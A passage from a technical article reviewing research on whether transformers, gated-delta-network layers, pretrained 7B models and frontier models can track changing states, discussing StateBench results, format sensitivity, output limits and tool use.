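| Transformer, no position encoding | Failed to generalize, with an immediate drop after 256 | Did not fully learn even the training lengths |
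| Transformer, RoPE | Degraded after roughly ten times the training length | Did not fully learn even the training lengths |
| GDN, original range | Perfect | Learned the training lengths, then degraded at once |
| GDN, extended range | Perfect | Worked to roughly ten times the training length |

Hybrids behaved much like the GDN layers they contained. Results at the general level again show a gap between what a model can represent and what it learns, since a GDN with the extended range can represent every finite automaton at every length.

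It is surprising that GDN can succeed on solvable problems when its eigenvalues are never negative. The rounding construction shows that some such solutions exist, but the networks may have used something simpler. StateBench chooses each increment to produce the value that the variable would have received in the general version. In the example above, the only possible values are 8, 11 and 81, and no two pairs of them have the same difference modulo 100. An increment of 3 therefore always leads to 11, and a network with access to the three values could treat "add 3" as "write 11". With 17 values, this shortcut would often be ambiguous, because 272 ordered pairs share only 99 non-zero increments. The shortcut therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could make many of the smaller problems easier than real modular counting.

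### Why did transformers fail on the easiest level?

The transformers' failure on r-trivial problems is more puzzling. C-RASP theory predicts success on all r-trivial automata, and even fixed-precision transformers can simulate them, so in principle limited numerical precision is unlikely to be the cause. Diluted attention is not an obvious cause either, because each variable keeps the same value throughout. Any assignment to the variable therefore gives the right answer, and longer problems generally contain more such assignments.

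The format of the text is a more plausible explanation. In the theory, each update is one symbol, but StateBench spreads an assignment over several tokens, such as a variable, an arrow and a number. An automaton that reads these tokens has to store the variable until it reads the value, then go back to waiting for the next assignment. Because it keeps returning to a state it has left, it isn't r-trivial, although an automaton that reads whole assignments is.

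To link each variable with its value, a transformer also has to use the order of nearby tokens. RoPE makes this easier, which would explain why it did much better here than no position encoding. Position encodings similarly helped the looped transformers in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* read swaps written as sentences. RoPE still has to handle distances that never occurred in training, which may be why it eventually failed too.

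The training procedures also differed. The networks of Yang and colleagues, which fitted the C-RASP prediction closely, were given the correct state at every step during training. The StateBench networks instead learned to predict text that ended in the final state. Their failures contradict the practical prediction but not the theorem behind it, which concerns an idealized learner.

### Pretrained models with seven billion parameters

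Petty and colleagues then tested Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B without training them on the task. They wrote each problem in six formats, including integer code, spreadsheet cells, people moving between rooms, and sentences modelled on the long-context benchmark RULER. The main results give each model's best score on any format, so they overstate how well it does on a typical one.

Both 7B models did well on r-trivial problems but reached only about 90% on aperiodic ones, even on fairly short inputs. On general problems they performed at chance at every length. Olmo Hybrid's architecture can represent general problems, so pretraining evidently did not teach it to use that ability here.

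Small pretrained models were almost perfect on r-trivial problems in the RULER format but close to chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells. Testing a model in only one format can therefore greatly overstate or understate how well it tracks state.

In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) trained a small classifier on problems in two formats, integer code and spreadsheets, to identify each update from the hidden vectors of Olmo Hybrid 7B, without changing the model. An ordinary program then applied the updates in order. This gave the exact final state on all 576 integer-code problems and 575 of 576 spreadsheet problems, so the model's vectors contained the individual updates in these two formats. In a similar test with a smaller model, a classifier trained on two formats failed completely on a third.

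### Frontier models, with and without tools

The StateBench paper also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On solvable and general problems, their performance fell to chance once inputs reached about 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The paper calls them reasoning models but does not state how much they could write before answering or whether they could use tools.

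These details matter because the theoretical limits on fixed-depth transformers do not apply to a model that can write enough intermediate steps. Lee retested three of the models with the benchmark's own prompt, a limit of 16,384 output tokens and the default reasoning effort. The table shows how many of 30 problems each model solved. A dash means Lee reported no result.

| Model and task | Default | Cut off by the limit | Limit of 65,536, high effort | With a code tool |
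|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, solvable, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | – | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, general, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | – | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, solvable, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, general, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, solvable, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, general, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Opus solved all 17 of the solvable problems that it finished, so its score there reflects the output limit more than its ability to track a state. GPT-6 Sol and Luna usually finished but answered incorrectly, and quadrupling the output limit barely helped. With a code tool, each of the three models solved at least 24 of 30 problems, presumably because a program can apply the updates exactly.

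Lee, who works at Attractor Dynamics, was mainly testing another method, in which the model reads the text in short chunks and only lists the updates in each, and an external program combines them. This method solved 29 or 30 problems in every row. The result shows that the models could read the updates, but it doesn't show that combining them was the only difficulty, because the models also no longer had to read a long text at once.

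Some frontier models can track S5 over long inputs by reasoning in text alone. Lee wrote documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times and asked models to work out, without tools, where everyone ended up. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, and four other models solved none. Sonnet's median reasoning grew from about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps to 27,700 for 1,000, nearly in proportion to the number of swaps. The sample was small, and each document listed one clearly numbered swap per line, so these results do not contradict the failures on StateBench. *PetriBench* (2026), another test of reasoning about changing states, also found that accuracy fell as problems got harder, even when models reasoned for longer.

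A low score alone doesn't show why a model failed. In one experiment, Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B to combine two permutations of five objects. Without visible reasoning, it was right in 3 of 100 cases and usually repeated the latest permutation. With written steps, it was right in 96. Combining two permutations takes only one merge, so a lack of layers cannot explain the failure. On a long input, a model might misread an update, retrieve an outdated value, make a mistake in its written reasoning or stop too early, and each of these would be scored simply as a wrong answer.

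High accuracy is just as ambiguous, since Li and colleagues found two different algorithms that produce it. Both their group and Tang and colleagues studied open models, whose internal vectors they could read and replace. Outside researchers cannot do this with the proprietary models in StateBench, and those models' written reasoning may not fully reflect their internal computation.
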